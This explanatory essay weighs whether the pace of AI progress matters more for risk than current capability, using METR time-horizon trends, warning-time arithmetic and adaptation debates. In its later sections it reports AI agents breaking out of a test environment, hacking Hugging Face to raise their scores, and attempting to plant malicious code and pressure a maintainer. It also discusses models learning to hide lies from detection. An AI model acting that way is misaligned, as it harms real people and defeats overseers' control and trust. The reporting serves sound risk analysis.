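# Whether the pace of AI progress matters more for risk than present capabilities, and how to forecast when large language models will be superseded

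## Capability level, rate of progress and paradigm

The capability level of artificial intelligence (AI) is what AI systems can do at a given moment, on some stated measure. The rate of progress, or pace, is how much that level changes per unit of time. People who disagree about the dangers of AI often disagree about which of the two matters more. Typically, one person says that current AI is too limited to be dangerous, and another replies that how fast it is improving matters more.

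Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, who have publicly taken opposite sides of this debate, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural network technology behind today's AI. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun told a meeting in Seoul in October 2026 that present AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He also said that AI evolves gradually, in many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear and take over. He had earlier said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that recent incidents of AI agents breaking into outside systems did not worry him, and he blamed them on badly designed containment.

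Hinton's position appears in a BBC interview that Taylor (2023) covered in *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*. He granted that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people, as far as he could tell. What worried him was the trend: "given the rate of progress, we expect things to get better quite fast". He has also compared present systems to a "cute tiger cub", according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

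Hinton and a sceptic could have agreed about AI's capability level in 2023 and still disagreed about what followed from it. Pace alone doesn't settle the question either, because the remaining distance also matters. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* compares AI progress to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, which is fast but may still be a long way from the far shore.

### Level, rate and the shape of growth

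The time horizon is one measure of a model's capability level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the evaluation group METR, proposed the measure and defined it as the time that humans typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

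Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months, roughly the pace that Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives for METR's original chart. It reaches 8 hours after one year, 64 after two and 512 after three. This growth is exponential, meaning that the level multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The doubling time stays at four months throughout, yet the first year adds 7 hours and the third adds 448. People can therefore call the same curve steady if they think in percentages, or accelerating if they think in hours.

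In symbols, if the starting level is *H*₀ and the doubling time is *d*, the level after time *t* is

*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*),

and the wait until it reaches some threshold *T* is *d* × log₂(*T*/*H*₀). Take a threshold of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. From one hour, at a doubling time of four months, the wait is a little over 29 months. Starting from two hours instead of one brings the date forward by just four months. Halving the doubling time cuts the whole wait in half, to under 15 months. On an exponential curve with a distant threshold, then, an error about the pace moves the forecast much more than a similar error about the present level. Close to the threshold the advantage disappears, because there is little waiting left to shorten.

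Brookings objects to a popular comparison between AI and a lake that fills by repeated doubling, because exponential growth in a finite system has to end and nothing guarantees that AI's growth will last even into the near future. The usual alternative is an S-curve, or sigmoid, which begins like an exponential and flattens as it approaches a limit. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains that cases in an epidemic follow this shape. Each patient infects others, so the total climbs faster and faster until the disease runs out of people to infect.

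Exponential curves and S-curves look alike at the start, which makes forecasting difficult. On the standard S-curve, the proportional growth rate falls in line with the share of the ceiling already reached. At a tenth of the ceiling, the rate is still nine-tenths of its initial value, and noise in the data can easily hide the difference. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every exponential eventually slows but points out that knowing this is not enough to predict when. Growth can also be faster than exponential for a while if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

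The apparent rate of progress also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, the way one degree Celsius always stands for the same amount of heating. Time horizons curve upwards over time, while the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, rises in closer to a straight line. Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend with the vertical axis stretched differently. If capability really were proportional to the time horizon, he notes, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous AI progress combined.

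Lewis's objection has little effect on rankings, because a model that does better on a good test is probably better at the underlying skill. It matters more for claims that AI is "accelerating" or "ten times better", which have a clear meaning only for a named measure. The arithmetic above gives a date for reaching a time horizon of 160 hours, but it can't be used to date a danger unless someone can connect the danger to that time horizon.

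Other measures track what goes into AI. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms, so halving the computation a method needs counts the same as doubling the number of chips. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but they leave open whether that brings linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between.

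### What a large language model is

Nearly all the systems in this debate are large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of text, and then to follow instructions, reason and act. A neural network is a large mathematical function containing numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts.

In the first stage, pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous collection of text.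 Knowing grammar and facts helps the network predict the next token, and being able to do a calculation helps it predict the calculation's last line.

Large language models almost always use the transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. Its central operation is attention, in which the network computes, for each token, how much weight to give the tokens before it and blends information from them accordingly. Training can process all positions in a text at the same time, which suits modern chips and made very large models practical. However, the computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length.

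After pretraining, a network only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the network on examples of helpful answers and often on human judgements of which of two answers is better. This step produced the chatbots of 2022.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a computer can check the result, for instance by comparing a final answer or running a program against tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says this is why programming and mathematics are natural targets. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to observe, as in choosing a new research direction. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to write out long chains of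 intermediate steps before they answer, so that using more computation at the time of use improves the results.

Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training, often built on artificial practice tasks, have started to match and overtake general pretraining in computing power. Some familiar criticism of LLMs is therefore dated. In 2024 LeCun said that LLMs were not as smart as a house cat and seemed intelligent because they were good at predicting the next word, as TechSpot reported. Next-word prediction is still the base of these systems, but it is now a smaller part of their training.

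Finally, developers turn an LLM into an agent by placing it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The agent can search the web or edit files for hours this way. The model's parameters normally stay frozen while it works, so it retains what it learns only as long as the text remains in its context window or in a store it can consult.

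Such agents could do a lot in late 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models at METR and concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft fixes.

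The same models did much worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A single figure for capability level does not show this unevenness, which matters for risk because only some dangerous tasks resemble programming.

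### Paradigm, AGI and world models

In AI, a paradigm is the design and training method that most leading systems share at a given time. The present one is the recipe just described. A successor would replace LLMs as the core of the most capable general systems. Genewein and colleagues count additions such as lasting memory as evolutions of the present paradigm and reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes such as completely new architectures, though the border between the two is open to dispute.

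Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at or above human level, though definitions vary. Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the median human on most cognitive tasks, while Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues require it to do most economically valuable work across a wide range of domains (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

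These definitions all describe what a system can do rather than how it works, so AGI is a capability level and cannot be an alternative to LLMs in the way another design could.

A world model, by contrast, is a design in which a system is trained to predict how an environment changes, including in response to the system's own actions. LeCun is interested in using world models for planning. In a talk reported by Brown University (2026), he explained that a machine that can predict the result of an action can compare several actions before taking one. It would be trained on video, audio and other sensory data as well as text. Chatellier (2026), in *From language models to world models*, notes that researchers still dispute the definition, with some stressing understanding how the world works and others predicting its future states.

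The question "will AGI or world models come after LLMs?" mixes a capability level, AGI, with a type of design, world models. LLMs might reach AGI with further training. A system built around a world model might reach it instead, or might replace LLMs in robots and elsewhere while staying well below AGI. The designs can also be combined, and many researchers want to build better world models into agents that still have an LLM at their core.

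### How pace and paradigm connect

People who say current AI is too limited to be dangerous may mean that today's systems cannot yet do enough harm, which is a claim about capability level. They may also mean that systems of this kind have a ceiling and will never be capable enough, which is a claim about the paradigm. Rapid progress is a good answer to the first claim but a weak answer to the second, because progress can stay fast until shortly before it levels off. LeCun makes both claims. At Brown, he dismissed the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS".

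Anyone who extends the present trend has to assume that LLMs will keep improving, or that something will replace them without a long gap. Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that current investment, scaling and improvement will persist. They add that AI research has slowed before, in periods known as "winters", and that another winter remains plausible.

In another of Alexander's examples, the airspeed record kept rising through three or four generations of engine, each of which followed an S-curve, improving until it reached a limit and a better one replaced it. A forecaster in the propeller age who extended the overall trend would have done well without knowing anything about jets. But the last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, nobody had enough reason to pay for the next, and the record has stood ever since.

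In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander argues that AGI is not necessarily far off even if it needs a new paradigm. Laboratories have little reason to abandon LLMs while extra computing power still improves them. If that stops, he expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out ideas they already have, and then progress to resume where it left off. The data centres would already exist, whereas laboratories needed much of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT to scale up.

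Genewein and colleagues give reasons to expect a more difficult transition to a new paradigm. A new approach may show its advantages only at large scale, and scaling it up could take heavy investment and engineering on hardware and software suited to the old one. They call forecasts beyond a paradigm shift "quite vacuous" because nobody knows what data, energy or computing power the new method would need. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, machine-learning researcher Nicholas Carlini also recommends wide margins of error, because the LLM approach may keep working or something may break.

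The disagreement is largely about the length of the gap. In the earlier example, with 29 months to go, a four-month pause followed by growth at the old pace would delay the threshold by four months and barely change the forecast, but a ten-year pause would make the measured doubling time almost irrelevant to the date. Even after a short gap, the old trend would be a poor guide if the successor improved at a different speed or started from a lower level than the LLMs it eventually overtakes.

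## How fast progress creates risk

AI Impacts makes the case for worrying about pace in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Advanced AI may bring very rapid changes in technology and society. People have less control over faster events because they need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response. If events move fast enough, people have almost no say in them, and a future that nobody steers will probably be bad. AI Impacts compares the time people need to respond to the part of a car's stopping distance that the car covers before the driver reacts.

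The pace of AI progress is how quickly more capable systems arrive and how quickly they then change other technologies and society. An AI agent may also act faster than the people it replaces, but that speed is part of its present capabilities, because it would remain even if all progress stopped.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried about AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. He thought such AI might be only one or two years away. Capabilities had risen smoothly for about a decade, and AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models. He expected an unusually painful shock to employment because workers and labour markets react slowly, and thought that slow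 adoption by companies would "merely buy us time".

In that essay Amodei called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he was asking for a slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* quotes him as calling the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down", and ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reports that he wanted safety measures to have time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed within hours, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Their word alone is weak evidence because all three sell AI and gain when customers and investors believe it is improving quickly, but the arithmetic behind the argument is easy to check independently.

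### Warning time and response time

Warning time, *W*, is the wait until AI reaches a dangerous level. With *L* for the present level and *T* for the dangerous one, it is once again the doubling time *d* multiplied by the number of doublings still to come:

*W* = *d* × log₂(*T*/*L*).

Society also needs some time, *R*, to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out. If *R* is longer than *W*, the danger arrives first. Faster progress shortens *W* but does not by itself shorten *R*, so people might cope with a danger at one pace and fail at a faster one, even though the dangerous level is the same.

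The longest time horizon that Kinniment and colleagues found among public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, and their estimate of the doubling time was about 3.6 months. Suppose that danger begins at 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, though nobody has tied a real danger to that number. Time horizons would have to grow by a factor of 6.2, or 2.6 doublings, to reach it. That would take about 9.5 months if the doubling time stays the same, which it may not. This would be enough warning for a safety programme that takes six months, but not for one that takes a year.

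The table shows how this warning time changes if the starting figures are wrong. Its last column repeats the calculation for a later moment, when the measured time horizon has reached 120 hours.

| Assumption | Warning time from 27 hours | Warning time from 120 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Both figures are right | 9.5 months | 1.7 months |
| The true level is half the measured one | 13.1 months | 5.3 months |
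| The true doubling time is 7.2 months | 18.9 months | 3.4 months |

Overestimating the level by a factor of two shifts the forecast date by one doubling time, here 3.6 months. Getting the doubling time wrong by a factor of two shifts the date by the entire remaining wait, which is 9.5 months when the current level is 27 hours but only 1.7 months when it is 120 hours. The two errors are equal when one doubling remains, so pace matters more than level only while more than one doubling is left.

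That comparison assumes the two errors are equally large, but in practice they are not. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR had treated those times as exact, although some were based on very few attempts and others were estimates for tasks no human had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the task times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

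In the example above, a 10% error in the doubling time moves the date by less than a month, while a factor of 2.3 in the level moves it by more than four months. With errors of those sizes, the level is the larger source of uncertainty whenever fewer than about twelve doublings remain. This counts against the claim that the exact level hardly matters because the pace matters more.

However, ErnestScribbler tested the trend up to now, and the future pace could differ from the past one by far more than 10%. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox's guide for policymakers from early 2026, describes how the doubling time fell from around 7 months to around 3.5 when developers taught models to reason step by step. Another such breakthrough could shorten it again. Fox advises policymakers to "watch the slope of the curve more than our current point on it", and thinks it unimportant whether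 the best model's true time horizon is 12 hours or 16. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that difference is about six weeks of progress, which matters little if a danger is several years off but makes his advice poor if the danger is six weeks away.

### Laws and tests that arrive late

If a law takes two years from first draft to taking effect, the time horizon grows about 11-fold in that period at a doubling time of 7 months, which is close to the long-run trend of 196 days in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). At a doubling time of 3.6 months, it grows about 100-fold. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports growth of about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. If the drafters had one-hour tasks in mind, models could handle 11-hour tasks by the time the law took effect at the slower rate, and 100-hour tasks at the faster. The danger need not have grown 100-fold,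 but the drafters would have had little chance to think about such systems.

Fast progress also makes it hard to know what to write rules about. Amodei says that even in its own safety policy, Anthropic repeatedly drew lines that seemed important in advance but turned out to be silly. He therefore favours starting with laws that require companies to be open about their safety practices, and adding more specific ones as evidence comes in.

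Some delays in Congress have little to do with the pace of AI. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the United States spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and safeguards for it, and that little followed. A bill on children's online safety, a much older problem, has stalled repeatedly. Slower AI progress would give Congress more time to act, though it has not used all the time it has already had.

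Ordinary legislation would also be too slow for some dangers at either pace. In his September essay, Amodei warned that swarms of AI agents outside anyone's control might seize the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. If he is right, a law that takes two years to pass would come too late.

Tests also go out of date. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). That same month, the best model had a measured time horizon of about 12 hours. When a model can do nearly everything in a test, the test no longer shows how good the model is. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of this range is more than twelve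 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 13 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Harder tests take longer to build. METR has to pay people to do a task to find out how difficult it is for humans. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars. For the same number of tasks, the hours and the cost double each time the tasks double in length.

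A new set of tasks that reaches four times the time horizon of today's best model would last for two doublings of that horizon, which take 14 months at the older pace and a little over 7 at the newer one. A person needs a month for a single attempt at a 167-hour task, and at the newer pace the models' time horizon would grow by about a fifth in that time. So far AI has not helped much with designing tests, since METR's staff found none of the models' own proposals useful.

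Even specialists find it hard to judge the pace of AI progress, and one striking result can be a poor guide to the trend. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the best at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, after the 12-hour result, she thought her forecasts for software were "much too conservative". In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her first forecast, though the comparison is rough because that figure came from newer and harder tasks.

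A measured trend also leaves out skills that AI does not have yet. Michael Dickens's essay *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, August 2026) criticizes the assumption that AI will get better at what it already does but learn nothing new. AI could not write working code until 2021, and then only in short snippets that needed checking. It has written code on its own only since 2025. In 2021 it could not reliably do arithmetic, and by the summer of 2026 it was settling old mathematical conjectures. Dickens concludes that the simplest extrapolation from the recent record is that AI will learn to do things it is currently bad at.

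If Dickens is right, the warning-time formula can overstate how much warning we will get. It needs a starting level above zero, so it can't be applied to a skill until models begin to show it, and by then the skill may already be fairly strong. Dickens does not claim to know which skills will come or in what order. His argument is a reason to distrust any plan that depends on AI staying bad at something for several years.

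### Less time after a warning incident

People find it easier to act on a danger when they have seen a smaller version of it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "warning shots" for cases in which fairly weak AI systems seek power in unintended ways, and people notice and stop them. A system might lie to its operators, break out of a contained environment or get into computers without permission. Carlsmith would rather such incidents happened early, when the systems are easier to control and the world has longer to learn from them. If strong systems follow very soon afterwards, researchers and governments will barely have begun to use the evidence.

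If dangerous systems are three doublings away when the first serious incident happens, the world has 21 months to learn from it with a doubling time of 7 months, and less than 11 months with a doubling time of 3.6 months. Carlsmith distinguishes fast progress from discontinuous progress, which exceeds what past trends would have predicted. Someone who follows the trend can foresee fast but steady progress and still have too little time to prepare.

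*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes such an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service they were allowed to use for downloading approved programs, and used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that helped them score higher. The attack involved thousands of actions over a weekend. The immediate harm was limited, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World*).

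OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July. Eight weeks later, eNCA reported that no AI bill in Congress seemed close to becoming law, and the House of Representatives had four working days left before members left to campaign. The government had introduced a voluntary security review for new models in early August, but its terms were still unclear. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 40% in eight weeks.

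The public also got this warning later than OpenAI did. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. New state laws require companies to report only far more harmful incidents, so OpenAI could have kept this one private. Fast progress alone does not explain this gap in the law. The sponsor of New York's law said an earlier version would have covered the incident, and that the final text was weaker after lobbying by technology companies.

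Slow progress might not be enough either. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who expects that if progress is gradual, people will notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic and will not go ahead with systems that keep failing. Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic. People may see a problem and fail to solve it, or fix only its symptoms. If developers penalise a model for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would catch. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people can detect, so incidents may become rarer without the systems becoming safer. And some companies will go ahead regardless, because they think the risk is small or want the profit.

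He draws a comparison with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest level in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still growing. Society needs time to respond to a risk, but having that time does little to guarantee an adequate response.

### A shorter adaptation buffer

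So far the danger has come from the most advanced systems, but a capability can also become dangerous because more people get access to it. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, worries in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that terrorists or criminals might use AI to attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

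The buffer ends because a given capability gets cheaper to reproduce. Each new best model costs more to train than the last, but once someone has reached a level of performance, the cost of matching it falls steeply. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later.

The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall. Suppose a dangerous capability first costs 1,000 times as much as a small group of attackers could pay. The cost has to halve about ten times before they can afford it, which takes about 40 months if it halves every four months and about 20 if it halves every two.

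The length of the buffer depends on how fast costs fall, which can differ from how fast the frontier advances. If a laboratory reaches the capability early only by spending more money, the date when attackers can afford it may not change, so the buffer gets longer. More efficient methods shorten the buffer because they lower costs for everyone who comes later. The doubling time of the time horizon reflects both higher spending and better methods, so it isn't enough on its own to predict how long a buffer will last.

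Toner suggests using the buffer for measures such as helping infrastructure operators improve their security, screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing a universal flu vaccine and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these have nothing to do with AI, and some could take years. Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to new capabilities, for instance by keeping their best models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a specific capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. If it lasts a couple of years, it will end around 2027.

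She does not promise that this approach will work. A new technique might suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". She is also less confident that adaptation would help against AI systems that act against human wishes, because people have long experience with criminals using new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

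### Whether society would respond faster

People tend to respond faster once they can see a danger, whereas the argument so far treats society's response time as fixed. *Always Account for Adaptation* illustrates this with its author's experience of the pandemic. In early March 2020 the author was stocking up on beans in a Helsinki supermarket, sure that society would never respond adequately and that the disease would overwhelm the hospitals. Most countries then reacted strongly. The response was late, clumsy and expensive, but hospitals mostly coped. The author had failed to consider that society would change its behavior as the danger grew.

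The same reasoning could apply to AI. According to the essay, most organisations have poor computer security mainly because attacks have not been common enough to justify spending more, so most could improve a lot at little cost if attacks increased. Similarly, when AI can fake any picture, people stop trusting pictures from unknown sources. On this view, much of the harm from AI will be the burden of adapting to it.

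Fast progress is most dangerous where the only effective responses are slow. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, infections doubled within days, far faster than any measure of AI progress. People could still respond because staying at home protected them and slowed the spread almost at once, whereas vaccines took most of a year even at record speed. Carlsmith likewise notes that some decisions, such as recalling a product, can be quick. A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and a power company can't replace its control systems in a week.

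Waiting for visible danger also delays the response. ABC News notes that Congress acted swiftly in the 2008 financial crisis and again in the pandemic, and quotes Senator Mark Warner, a former technology executive, as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." In both crises, people were already suffering serious harm by the time Congress acted, but the country could recover from it. If the equivalent moment for AI comes with one doubling left, then at the recent pace Congress will have 3.6 months to act.

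AI Impacts lists an objection to its own argument, which is that AI may speed up the response as well as the danger. Halving the doubling time does no harm if the response time halves too. This is plausible for software, because AI can already find security flaws and draft fixes for them in large numbers, but it is less plausible for elections, court cases and negotiations between governments. AI Impacts also notes that the argument from speed seems to apply to many technologies, including some that have not seemed worth worrying about, and that it is unclear how much humanity's survival has ever depended on deliberate steering.

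Society can also shorten its response time by preparing before it sees any danger. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread and recommends building up the ability to avoid, defend against and remedy harmful uses of AI. Better preparation would make a given pace of AI progress less risky.

*Always Account for Adaptation* accepts that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities were secret, concentrated and very sudden, and regards these conditions as central to any plausible story of disaster. The July incident tested the first condition, secrecy. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. But the public found out only because OpenAI chose to disclose that the models were its own, and many details of what the agents did were still secret when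 Booth wrote about the incident.

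## When present capabilities matter more, and when speed may help

Warning time is useful only for dangers that have not arrived yet. If today's models can already do something harmful, slowing progress comes too late to prevent it. Some people who doubt that pace matters argue that AI causes harm mainly through how people use it, and that use spreads much more slowly than capabilities improve. In some economic models, faster progress even makes the world safer because it shortens a dangerous period.

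### Dangers that depend on a fixed level

Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target concerns the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. For example, a government that wants to know how close companies are to AGI has a frontier target. A fixed-capability target concerns one ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, and stays the same as the frontier advances.

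A policy can work for one of these targets and fail for the other. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips, so a government can try to limit who has that many, for instance through export controls. Those controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. After a few years of falling costs, eight may be enough to run a model with the dangerous ability. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching everyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

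If every AI company stopped improving its best models tomorrow, no new abilities would arrive, but existing ones would remain, and more people could get access to them. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, companies would have to withhold the model and stop others from matching it, which is a different task from slowing progress.

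In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation from April 2025, Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would support a pause in AI development if, in a trial, AI successfully talked random high-school students through making smallpox. Narayanan preferred screening the necessary materials and checking buyers' identities, and called a pause one of the least effective responses. When Cotra pressed him, he accepted that some kind of pause could be warranted if the evidence was strong and the pause would affect what attackers could get. A pause would make no difference if freely downloadable models were already as good as the best private ones.

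A test in July 2026 showed that AI agents can already behave harmfully. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity exercise. (OpenAI's incident that month was separate.) According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran seven models 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took unapproved actions on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

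The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how often the public versions of these models would behave this way, but they show that models existing in July 2026 were capable of it.

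In October AISI (2026) returned to the incident to study alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most prominent in Mythos 5, but the researchers found similar results in other developers' models, so withdrawing one product would not have removed it.

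Pace still matters for dangers like these. If frontier models stopped improving, hospitals and power companies could work through a list of threats that was no longer growing. Pace also contributed to AISI's own mistake. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

Some people argue that the frontier matters most even for a fixed danger, because defenders can use the newest models against attackers who have older ones. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. But a new model doesn't protect a hospital until someone has built the model's abilities into the security software the hospital uses. She therefore treats defending with newer models as only one use of the adaptation buffer.

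### Whether harm follows capability or use

A company can release a much better model in a day, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the effects on society to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. They separate AI methods, such as LLMs, from the applications that companies build with them and from adoption, when people and organisations start using those applications. Narayanan uses programming as an example in his slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. The LLM is the method, an AI code editor is the application, and adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps.

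Each stage has its own limits on speed. Research on methods may slow because researchers crowd around popular ideas, as they did when they neglected neural networks for decades. Applications take time because many have to learn from real use, where errors can do harm. The program AlphaZero learned games such as chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. But this took over two decades because safety limited how fast each round could expand. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each one.

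Adoption is slowest where mistakes can do serious damage. Epic, a medical software company, offered hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could use the treatment to predict the illness. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

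Even where safety is less of a concern, organisations need time to change how they work. Electric power brought little measurable productivity gain for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

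Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the speed of progress in methods is "not directly relevant to the question of impacts", because benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment. A sudden jump in what models can do would still have to pass through product development and adoption before it changed much. On this view, the best defences are usually outside the model. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from phishing, but email filters and browser warnings can stop phishing whoever wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a seriously misaligned system would get the chance to do great damage, because organisations would expect it to perform reliably on less important work first. They leave military AI out of the analysis.

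Sarma and colleagues use a similar division but draw a different conclusion about danger. Their three stages are the existence of a capability, usually inside the company that developed it; its deployment in widely used products; and the start of measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Labour and education policy can wait for economic evidence, but safety and security measures should respond to the capability itself, because it can have serious consequences before many people use it.

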